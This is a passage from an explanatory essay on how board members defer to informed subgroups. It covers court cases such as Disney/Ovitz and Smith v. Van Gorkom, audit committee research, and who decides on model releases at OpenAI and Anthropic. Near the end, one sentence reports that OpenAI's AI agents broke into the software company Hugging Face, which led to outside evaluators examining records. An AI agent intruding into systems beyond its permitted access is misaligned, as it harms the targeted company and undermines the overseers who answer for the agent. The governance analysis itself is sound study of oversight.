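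The same problem affects committees that deal with technical subjects. *Build a Better Board* cites life-science start-ups that create science committees to make sure they follow a regulatory protocol. A start-up with a difficult protocol needs a committee more and is also more likely to break the rules. To judge whether the committee helps, a researcher would need to find start-ups that had similarly difficult protocols but no committee.

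The reforms of 2002 help with this, because lawmakers and stock exchanges imposed them whether or not companies wanted more committee work. But they applied to listed companies generally at about the same time, and committee activity rose even at companies that already complied. So there is no good comparison group, as with the American drug panels, which all changed their voting on the same day. The reforms also gave boards more compliance work, and one director quoted in the working paper complained that reporting requirements took up over half of a board's time. A fall in value after 2002 could come from that burden rather than from separating outsiders and insiders.

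Adams and colleagues try to address this with statistical instruments, which are factors that should affect a company's value only through how its board works. One is the directors' experience on other boards, since a director used to frequent meetings may bring that habit. Another is the company's own past board activity. The first would mislead if directors of struggling companies tend to sit on the boards of other struggling companies, and the second if old problems both caused the earlier meetings and still depress the company's value. The instruments make the result more credible but can't rule out these possibilities.

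Some boards also have an executive committee, a small group with broad powers to act for the full board. It comes closer to an informed subgroup than a committee of outsiders does. *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value* (2019) finds that companies with an executive committee have lower market values, and that the use of these committees has declined sharply. The study attributes the decline partly to better technology, and concludes that the committees' costs generally outweigh their benefits. But a board dominated by its chief executive may be more willing to create one, and that domination could itself lower the company's value. The result also doesn't show whether the other directors deferred to the committee or delegated the work to it.

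### Rank among directors

Directors also defer to one another without forming a committee. In *Board Informal Hierarchy and Firm Financial Performance*, He and Huang (2011) studied the unofficial ranking among a company's directors, based on who defers to whom. They found that companies performed better when this ranking was clear. They explain in an account from their university (HKUST, 2013) that boards meet rarely and briefly and that a director's job is vague, so it helps if everyone knows who should lead the discussion.

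This is the most favourable statistical evidence for deference inside boards, but it concerns how clearly directors are ranked, not how much the top-ranked director knows. Earlier research reviewed in *Who's the Boss at the Top?* found that the directors with the highest social status have the most influence on decisions. Status may come from knowing the business, but also from wealth, age or a famous career elsewhere. A clear ranking would save a board time whatever the source of the status.

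Success could also produce the clear ranking among directors. When profits are good, directors have little reason to challenge whoever usually leads, but a bad year may start an argument over who should. A more informative study would compare decisions within the same companies, separating those on which the highest-ranked director was an expert from those on which she was not. If boards followed her equally often on both, they would be deferring to her rank.

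## Corporate boards seen through court records and interviews

A lawsuit can reveal what each director knew when a meeting began, which votes and committee lists don't record. Shareholders' lawyers can demand memos, faxes and telephone logs and question the directors under oath.

The Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz, a powerful Hollywood agent, as president in 1995 and fired him after about 14 months. His contract entitled him to severance worth about $130 million, and shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, whose courts hear many of the disputes inside large American companies. Judge Chandler's opinion, *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2005), reconstructed the hiring from the testimony of 24 witnesses and more than a thousand exhibits.

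### How Disney hired Michael Ovitz

Disney's board had fifteen members. Four of them formed the committee that set executives' pay: its chairman Irwin Russell, the former Disney chairman Raymond Watson, the actor Sidney Poitier and the newspaper publisher Ignacio Lozano. Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive and chairman, had been Ovitz's friend for nearly 25 years. In mid-July 1995 he had Russell, who was also his personal lawyer, negotiate the financial terms of Ovitz's contract.

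Russell knew the terms were extraordinary. He wrote a memo warning that Ovitz would get far more stock options than Disney or other American companies normally granted, which would "raise very strong criticism". He gave it to Eisner and to Ovitz, the man he was negotiating with, but not to any other director, including those on his own committee.

On 10 August Russell and Watson met Graef Crystal, a pay consultant, to work out what the contract was worth. Crystal put it at about $24 million a year. He then wrote a letter objecting to a $50 million guarantee on the options, which he thought would give Ovitz a high return at low risk. Russell replied that the clause would not work that way. Eisner was the only other director to whom he showed the letter. At this point only Eisner, Russell and Watson knew the details of the deal.

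Two other directors, the general counsel Sanford Litvack and the finance chief Stephen Bollenbach, learned of the talks on 12 August and were unhappy. At Eisner's house the next day they refused to report to Ovitz, and Ovitz gave way. On 14 August Eisner and Ovitz signed a letter with the main terms, subject to approval by the pay committee and the board, and Disney announced the hiring. Russell telephoned Poitier, who was on his yacht in Sardinia, and told him the terms. Watson telephoned Lozano, and Eisner telephoned the other directors.

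Disney's shares rose 4.4% in a day, adding more than $1 billion to the company's value. Chandler concludes that the letter did not legally bind Disney, but that the directors who knew about it regarded the hiring as a "done deal." The board could have turned Ovitz down quietly in early August, but by September, after the announcement, it would have had to withdraw an appointment that investors had applauded. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter gains when the alternative to his proposal is bad, and Eisner had made the alternative worse himself.

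The pay committee met on 26 September for about an hour. Russell recalled that the Ovitz contract took 25 to 30 minutes. The committee also considered other executives' pay and 121 grants of stock options, and recommended a $250,000 fee for Russell's work on the deal. The members had a summary of the contract's terms but not the draft, and Watson explained his calculations. Crystal was available by telephone, but nobody called him, and all four members voted yes.

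The full board met immediately afterwards. Eisner led the discussion, Watson and Russell answered questions, and nobody told the other directors that Litvack and Bollenbach had objected. The board elected Ovitz president unanimously. It did not vote on his contract, because it had delegated executive pay to the committee.

The board left the pay to the committee and ratified the appointment. Within the committee, Russell and Watson had settled the terms and Poitier and Lozano approved them, which is the same pattern on a smaller scale. Poitier knew Ovitz's reputation and thought he would be good for Disney, so he seems to have agreed with the hiring rather than deferred. He and Lozano more likely deferred on the pay, since neither could remember any discussion of Crystal's view that no comparable company president earned enough to justify the package.

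Litvack and Bollenbach had already secured what they wanted, which was to keep reporting to Eisner, before casting votes that might seem to go against their earlier view. A bargain explains those votes at least as well as deference does.

Chandler gives two reasons why the board was generally willing to follow Eisner. Eisner had run Disney very successfully for eleven years, which is a sensible reason to trust his judgement. He had also filled the board with friends and acquaintances. One director ran a school that three of Eisner's children had attended and to which Eisner had donated substantial sums. The trial record documents both reasons but doesn't show how much each contributed to any director's vote.

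The case also shows that minutes can mislead. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, describes a board meeting on 25 November 1996, when the directors already knew that Eisner was going to fire Ovitz. The only action concerning Ovitz in the minutes is his renomination to the board for three years, so a historian with only the minutes would have concluded that the board still supported him. One director explained that Ovitz was in the room, and that leaving him out would have been a "public hanging".

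Testimony has its own weaknesses, since the directors were describing events from nine years earlier and had an incentive to remember being well informed. Poitier first testified that he had heard about the contract at the September meeting, then said at the trial that Russell had telephoned him in August. Chandler accepted the later version, and a memo that Russell wrote on 18 August also mentions the calls.

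### Why the Disney directors won

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. In the Disney case, shareholders could overcome that presumption only by showing gross negligence or bad faith. Chandler called Eisner's conduct a poor model for other executives and wrote that the directors had fallen well short of best practice. But he found them at most ordinarily negligent, which did not overcome the presumption.

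Chandler judged the pay committee's knowledge by what its members had learned by the end of the September meeting. They had the main terms in writing, two colleagues who had studied them closely, and an expert's analysis that they had no reason to doubt. The sums were also small for Disney, which had revenues of almost $19 billion in fiscal 1996. The head of its film studio could apparently commit nearly $250 million to two films on his own authority. Chandler ruled that the eleven directors outside the committee had no duty to analyse the contract.

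The Supreme Court agreed, and asked whether the committee could have known how much it would cost to fire Ovitz early. If Disney fired him after a year without good cause, it would owe four more years of salary and bonus at $8.5 million a year, plus a $10 million fee. That comes to $44 million before any discount for early payment, and the summary of terms contained everything needed to calculate it. The options, which turned out to be worth about $91.5 million, were harder to value. The court accepted that members could estimate their value from Watson's figures and Disney's earlier option grants to Eisner and his late deputy.

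The court also said that an expert should have prepared a table showing what Ovitz would receive under each foreseeable outcome, including his dismissal in each year of the contract. Somebody who understood the table should then have explained it to all four committee members, and the committee should have attached it to the minutes. This would have taken one extra page and perhaps half an hour.

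### The two-hour sale of Trans Union

The Disney shareholders hoped to repeat the result of *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger they did not understand. Jerome Van Gorkom was chief executive of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 he decided that a buyer might pay $55 a share, when the market price was about $38. He chose the figure by asking whether a buyer could borrow most of the money and repay it from Trans Union's income, and he had not commissioned a valuation.

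Van Gorkom took the idea to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, who agreed to the price but demanded an answer within three days. On Friday Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes and didn't mention that he had proposed the price himself. The draft agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. The finance chief said that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, but that he had not tried to value the company. After two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

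| | Trans Union, 1980 | Disney, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Sale of the company for $734 million | Hiring and pay of a president |
| Notice | About a day, without the subject | Six weeks after the public announcement |
| Discussion | Two hours | About half an hour in committee, after telephone calls |
| Papers | None | A summary of the terms |
| Prior study | No valuation of the company | Two directors and a consultant had valued the contract |
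| Senior managers | Mostly opposed | Mostly in favour |
| Result | Directors liable | Directors won |

Trans Union's directors were experienced and well informed about the company's operations. Of the five outside directors, four were chief executives and the fifth was a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. Their mistake was deferring to Van Gorkom on the company's value, which he knew little more about than they did. In the earlier voting examples, too, deference did the most damage when the supposed expert had no advantage. By contrast, Poitier and Lozano relied on colleagues who had at least done the calculations.

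The ruling alarmed directors, and their insurance premiums rose sharply. Delaware's legislature responded by adding section 102(b)(7) to the state's corporation statute. The section lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. According to Open Casebook, such clauses are now standard, and a Delaware court probably would not impose liability on the same facts today.

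### When the law protects a director who defers

Section 141(c) of the same statute lets a board delegate most decisions to a committee, but not the approval of a merger that needs a shareholder vote. Trans Union's board therefore had to decide on the sale itself, while Disney's could leave the contract to four people. Directors have a reason to delegate formally. The eleven Disney directors who never studied the contract were safer from liability than they would have been if the board had kept the decision and approved whatever the committee recommended.

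Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, board committees or outside experts. Directors who rely on an expert must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. In Van Gorkom's case, the court added that a report must be relevant to the decision and that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". It found that a twenty-minute talk about an agreement the speaker had not read did not qualify.

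These rules encourage boards to obtain a report but do much less to encourage directors to question it. Chandler protected the Disney committee partly because no member knew of anything wrong with Crystal's analysis. A director who reads closely and finds a mistake can no longer claim not to have known, so she has to speak up or accept more legal risk than a colleague who didn't read the report. The threat of damages could have given directors a reason to study the report even when their votes were unlikely to decide the outcome. Section 102(b)(7) removes most of that threat unless they act in bad faith. The law firm Perkins Coie (2006) noted that, in the Disney appeal, the Supreme Court refused to treat a decision made without adequate information as bad faith in itself.

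### Enron's committees

Relying on a committee makes little sense if the committee doesn't know much either. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had separate board committees for finance, auditing and pay. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the pay committee approved about $750 million in cash bonuses for 2000, apparently without any member adding them up. The company's net income that year was $975 million.

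The board had also let Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that did business with Enron, and it relied on the pay committee to check what he earned from them. The committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked a company official for the figures, did not get them and let the matter drop, so nobody carried out the check the rest of the board was relying on. Directors learned only in October 2001 that Fastow had made about $45 million from the partnerships.

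But ignorance explains only part of Enron's failure. According to Time's *Enron's Board Games*, the Senate report concluded that directors knew about extensive off-the-books deals and conflicts of interest and did little about them. A lawyer for the board called the report "very unfair". The investigators were also looking back after the bankruptcy, when the warning signs were much easier to see. Still, a committee chairman who asked twice for a number and never got it could tell at the time that something was missing.

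### The duty to monitor

Delaware directors can also be liable for failing to notice trouble. In the Caremark case of 1996, Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they don't try to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore it. They are not liable merely because the system works badly.

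Boeing's directors faced such a claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that managers had no set procedure for reporting on it. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against the directors go ahead. They settled that year for $237.5 million, to be paid by insurers, so the allegations never went to trial.

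The Disney case bears on how much the Boeing case can prove. In 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the Disney case proceed because the alleged facts, "if true", supported the shareholders' claims. Two years later, after hearing the evidence, the same court found for the directors.

After the Boeing decision, the board of a company that makes something dangerous has a strong reason to set up a safety committee, put safety on the agenda and keep minutes to prove it. This should help information reach directors. But the committee also becomes an informed subgroup, and the other directors may lawfully rely on its reports. A board can therefore satisfy its duty of oversight while most of its members still know very little about safety.

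### Centro and the duty to read the accounts

An Australian court required more of individual directors in *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The shopping centre owner Centro had published accounts for 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term, and it soon had trouble refinancing its debts. Its managers, its auditors and the board's audit committee had all missed the error. Justice John Middleton ruled that the directors had broken the law by approving the accounts.

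The directors argued that they had relied on capable people and that the board papers were long and complicated. Middleton accepted that directors may use other people's work, but held that each director must read and understand the accounts and compare them with what he or she already knows about the company. The directors did not need to be accountants to notice that the accounts listed debts they knew were due soon under the wrong heading. They could also have asked for shorter board papers if they were getting too much to read.

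A personal duty to read the board papers gives directors a reason to study them even on a large board, because each director can be liable regardless of how the others vote. The duty also discourages directors from relying on others to check the papers for them. That reliance failed at Centro, where the board relied on the committee and the committee relied on the managers and auditors.

The duty makes directors spend time checking work that specialists have already done, and it may lead some to turn down seats on the boards of complicated companies. In the Centro case, the court neither fined nor banned the non-executive directors, although a public finding that they had broken the law must have hurt. The ruling concerned annual accounts, which Australian law requires directors to approve themselves. A director with some financial training can spot a debt listed in the wrong place, but she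 might learn nothing from reading an engineer's calculations for a spillway with equal care.

### What directors and auditors say about audit committees

Court cases over-represent failures. If Ovitz had been a success, nobody would have sued, and the only record of the committee's half-hour discussion would have been a few lines in the minutes. Researchers who want to know about ordinary boards have to interview directors or get permission to watch boards meet.

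Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 members of audit committees at American listed companies. Many said they tried to monitor the accounts seriously and avoided joining committees that existed only for show. But the interviews also revealed largely ceremonial practices. Few people would tell a researcher that they sit on a committee for show, so the interviews can establish that both kinds of practice exist but not how common each is.

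For *On the Constitution of Audit Committee Effectiveness* (2006), Gendron and Bédard interviewed people who attended audit committee meetings at three Canadian companies, including directors, managers and auditors. In an earlier paper on the same companies, written with Gosselin, they reported that committee members spent much of their effort asking managers and auditors challenging questions and judging the answers. The researchers had chosen committees that seemed to work well, so this is evidence of what a good committee can do.

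The 2006 study found that people also judged a committee by what happened outside its meetings. Turley and Zaman (2007) went further in *Audit Committee Effectiveness*, a study of one British company, and concluded that the committee had its most important effects through informal contacts rather than formal meetings. These contacts resemble pre-meetings, but they didn't necessarily produce agreements for others to approve. A chair who phones the auditor before a meeting may be settling an answer with him or finding out what to ask there.

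Auditors have less reason than directors to flatter the audit committee. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 36 auditors for *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (2002), and many thought audit committees were too weak to stand up to management. Several years after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, the same researchers interviewed 30 auditors, who said that committees had become much more active and knowledgeable but that managers often still had great influence over which auditor the company hired. The auditors' accounts support the directors' claim that their committees did real work, but they also describe limits to the committees' independence.

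Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer avoided relying on directors' own accounts by analysing video recordings of board meetings at a small number of Australian companies. Participation varied greatly between directors and between agenda items. A single board could have a lively discussion of one subject and leave another to two or three people. This fits the idea that directors defer on some subjects and not on others, but silence, like a yes vote, can have several explanations. A silent director may be deferring, may have nothing to add to a routine item, or may have had her questions answered by telephone the day before. Boards with the most to hide are also unlikely to let researchers film them.

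## Who decides on safety inside AI companies

Before an AI company releases a new model, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. The employees who test the model usually know the most about this. They try to find out, for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent that. Their results go to executives, and sometimes on to directors who have full-time jobs elsewhere.

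Many large developers describe this route in a safety framework, a public document on how the company will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A framework can show who has the right to decide. Real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, also depends on who understands the test results and whether the next body can check them without relying on the people it oversees.

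### From test results to OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), staff describe a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both reports. It judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, then recommends next steps to OpenAI's leadership. The leaders decide, and the framework allows them to do so without involving the group.

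So the group that studies the evidence most closely can only advise. It should still get its way when the leaders haven't studied the model themselves and broadly share its aims. But OpenAI's leaders differ considerably from the water company's twelve directors. They may have technical views of their own, and they have commercial reasons to release a model. Because they can skip the group's advice, the group also has some reason to save its objections for the worst cases.

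The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, sits above the leadership. Under the framework, it can see the company's safety processes, review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. The board can reverse a decision. However, the committee has to know what to ask for, and the answers come from the executives whose decisions it is reviewing.

### How OpenAI's safety committee gained a veto

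OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, made up of four directors and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). The directors were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The employees included the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members knew a great deal about OpenAI's models, but six of the nine were Altman and people who worked for him.

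Altman left the committee that September, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. The committee could now supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until the company addressed the committee's concerns. It had gained power and independence, but the people who ran the tests no longer sat on it. Adams and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off at American companies, where outside directors seemed to know less when committees without insiders did more of the work.

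In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, has reviewed how well OpenAI is keeping them.

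Under these commitments, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board but also oversees safety at the for-profit company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

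Since September 2024, the committee has been able to do more than advise, but the board has not given it the whole decision. Executives still choose which models to build and when to propose a release, and the committee can halt a release. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the executives initiate and implement decisions, while the committee ratifies them. If the committee can halt a release without asking the full board, the board has delegated a veto to it.

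It is less clear whether the committee must approve a release or whether a release can go ahead unless the committee objects. O'Brien writes that the committee can halt releases, while Kolter, in the same article, says it can "request delays". Not For Private Gain reports that the committee should have a contractual right of approval, but that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security".

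How deference would work, and what trace it would leave, depends on whether members must approve each release or intervene to stop one. If every release needs a vote, the members have to consider each one, even if they approve most of them with little scrutiny. If they have to intervene to stop a release, they can defer by doing nothing, and there may not even be a unanimous vote for anyone to misread.

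### Who sits on OpenAI's two boards

In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. The Foundation said he would attend the for-profit board's meetings only as a non-voting observer. The agreements required that by late October 2026 OpenAI have two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. Kolter was already one, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement.

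| | Foundation board | For-profit board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Director | Observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Director | Non-voting observer | Member |
| Three others, including Paul Nakasone | Directors | Directors | Members in November 2025 |
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Left in 2024 |
| Sam Altman | Director | Director | Left in 2024 |

Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Because the boards overlap so much, most members of the Foundation's board are overseeing themselves when they oversee the for-profit's board. These members attend annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations, but a director who has approved a release schedule for the company does not bring a fresh view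 to it an hour later as a director of the Foundation.

If the three earlier members are still there, the committee now has five. The two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, are the only members with no vote on the for-profit board. If the committee decides by majority, those two need one of the other three to stop a release. The committee may therefore have its own informed subgroup, whose members would change with the subject. Nakasone used to lead US Cyber Command, so the others might reasonably follow him on network security and Christiano on whether a model has hidden aims.

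Christiano makes it more likely that the committee can understand a report without help from the people who wrote it. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which should help him question the staff, though he may share some of their assumptions. He also advises the US government centre that evaluates AI models, and the Foundation says he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

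In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The statement puts a director's view on record before he votes, which the fourth test for deference requires. If OpenAI published his later votes, outsiders could compare them with the statement.

The committee's other weakness is staffing. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but as of early September 2026 it had no chief executive. An unpublished agreement requires OpenAI to give the Foundation reasonable personnel and resources free of charge, so the committee may have helpers that outsiders don't know about. But if the company chooses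 and manages those helpers, they would be a less independent source of information than staff the committee hired itself.

### Anthropic's executives, directors and trustees

Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, two executives make the safety decisions. Staff send their reports on a model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy. The two executives share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees elect most of the directors. The trust receives the decision, the safeguards report and any feedback on it before the company releases a model.

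Under this policy, the board approves changes to the rules, and the company consults the trust about them. The board also receives the reports on individual models, but decisions about those models do not need its approval. Directors can still object after receiving a report, and the board can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic had no standing group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The two executives asked for feedback from inside and outside the company when reaching their conclusions. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

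Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 drops the commitment to pause even if competitors do not, and Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. The study's scores predate this version, so some of the steps above may have changed too. Removing the commitment makes it more important who decides, because executives and directors must now judge whether stopping is worth what the company would give up, as well as whether a model has reached the threshold for stopping.

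By October 2026 Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan presumably knows how to weigh evidence about a risky product, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they have more reason than Kolter and Christiano to rely on the company's staff or bring in outside experts. They can only advise the other directors unless the board has given them the power to stop a release.

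The trust has five seats. Anthropic describes its trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who co-led a California working group on advanced AI, and the economist Ben Bernanke. The trustees hold no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, which removes one reason to favour a release but does not help them understand a technical report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

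The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors who refuse to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the board had seven seats in early October 2026. Four were the trust's to fill, of which Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings held three and the fourth was vacant. The other directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. While the fourth seat was empty, the trust's directors were only half of the sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

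Anthropic changed this structure for its stock market debut, which The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) covered that November. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects a majority of the directors. A press summary, HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, reports that the trust elects three directors, the shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh, whose appointment or removal needs the nominating committee's consent. The founders will probably control that committee, and The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. If they do control it, they can block the director who would give the trust its majority.

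The seven founders also form a bloc with its own written rules. They jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes in ordinary shareholder decisions, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If they decide by majority, four founders can outvote all the other shareholders. This is another caucus inside a caucus, but holding one share makes the founders vote as a bloc, whereas the fifteen directors in the earlier example had only promised to. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

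These votes determine who stays, but none of them decides whether a model is safe. The founders have been there since 2021 and keep their votes for as long as they remain involved, while trustees serve one-year terms, though they can presumably re-elect one another. The people with the longest memory of past safety decisions are therefore mostly those the trust is meant to check. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how easily someone could dissolve the trust. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) does close with a commentary by the trustees, and the company plans to repeat the report every year, which gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public.

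### What twelve companies had put on paper

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a study that scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this best combination was largest for governance (20% against 75%), even though board risk committees and internal auditors have a long history in banking, nuclear power and aviation.

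The researchers found board-level oversight of risk at only three of the twelve companies. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% each. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or to a risk management committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports and approved changes to the policy but had no designated risk committee. So only OpenAI and Naver clearly assigned oversight to particular directors. The table shows the scores of the companies most relevant here.

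| | Governance overall | Board-level risk oversight | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Microsoft explains its arrangements in more detail than the others. It specifies which types of senior executive have the authority to manage risks, includes its framework in the company's independent internal audit, and reviews capabilities at least every six months. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but doesn't clearly define the job. All of this is below board level. Microsoft's directors may well discuss dangerous models, but the framework doesn't assign that task to any particular group of them.

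Google DeepMind says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework, which could mean a committee of Alphabet's directors or a few managers. Meta says a leadership team makes decisions. It commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which might exclude a model no more dangerous than one already on the market. xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system, and leaves itself discretion at almost every step.

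An outsider can't tell which directors at these three companies, if any, form the informed subgroup on safety, but such a subgroup may exist. The researchers stress that they scored what companies had written, and that a company with a thin framework may have better internal governance than one with a long document. They also had to judge how much credit to give vague promises. The frameworks are from 2025 and may be outdated, as Anthropic's new committee shows.

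Boards may matter less at these companies than the managers beneath them. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a full risk committee of managers, which included its general counsel and its head of technology risk. The researchers found that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead and faced little challenge from directors. A board in that position leaves the decision to management more than it defers to an expert subgroup, possibly without anyone having chosen that arrangement.

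### What the law adds

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware probably contain the most specific government demands on a safety committee. They cover who may chair the committee, whose meetings the chair may attend and what the committee can halt. They also require regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorneys general, and let an attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general can therefore get advice from people OpenAI did not choose, while the committee itself is not known to have such a source. These terms apply only to OpenAI, because it needed permission to restructure.

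California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies more widely. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and what counts as a violation is still unclear. The Standard put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a fine would hardly change a decision there, though a public finding against the company might.

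A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found it narrower. The new framework applies largely to models that OpenAI releases. It also omits the responsibility of the Safety Advisory Group, the group that comes closest to an informed subgroup, for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may still follow the Preparedness Framework in full, but it does so by choice.

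The European code instead requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A regulator with its own specialists can ask follow-up questions that a reader of a public document can't.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could give directors a second source of information. OpenAI had already let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records after its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding such access. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access". On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators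 whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

Under the programme OpenAI announced in November, staff from four organisations will work as embedded assessors, with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

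Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that autumn, said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to drop the promise quietly. OpenAI says it fired him for mishandling sensitive information, which he disputes, so neither side is neutral. The company also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to give assessors more access over time. Some limits are reasonable, since a company has secrets valuable to competitors. But an approved list of contacts lets management decide who informs the people checking it, much as executives already decide who informs the directors.

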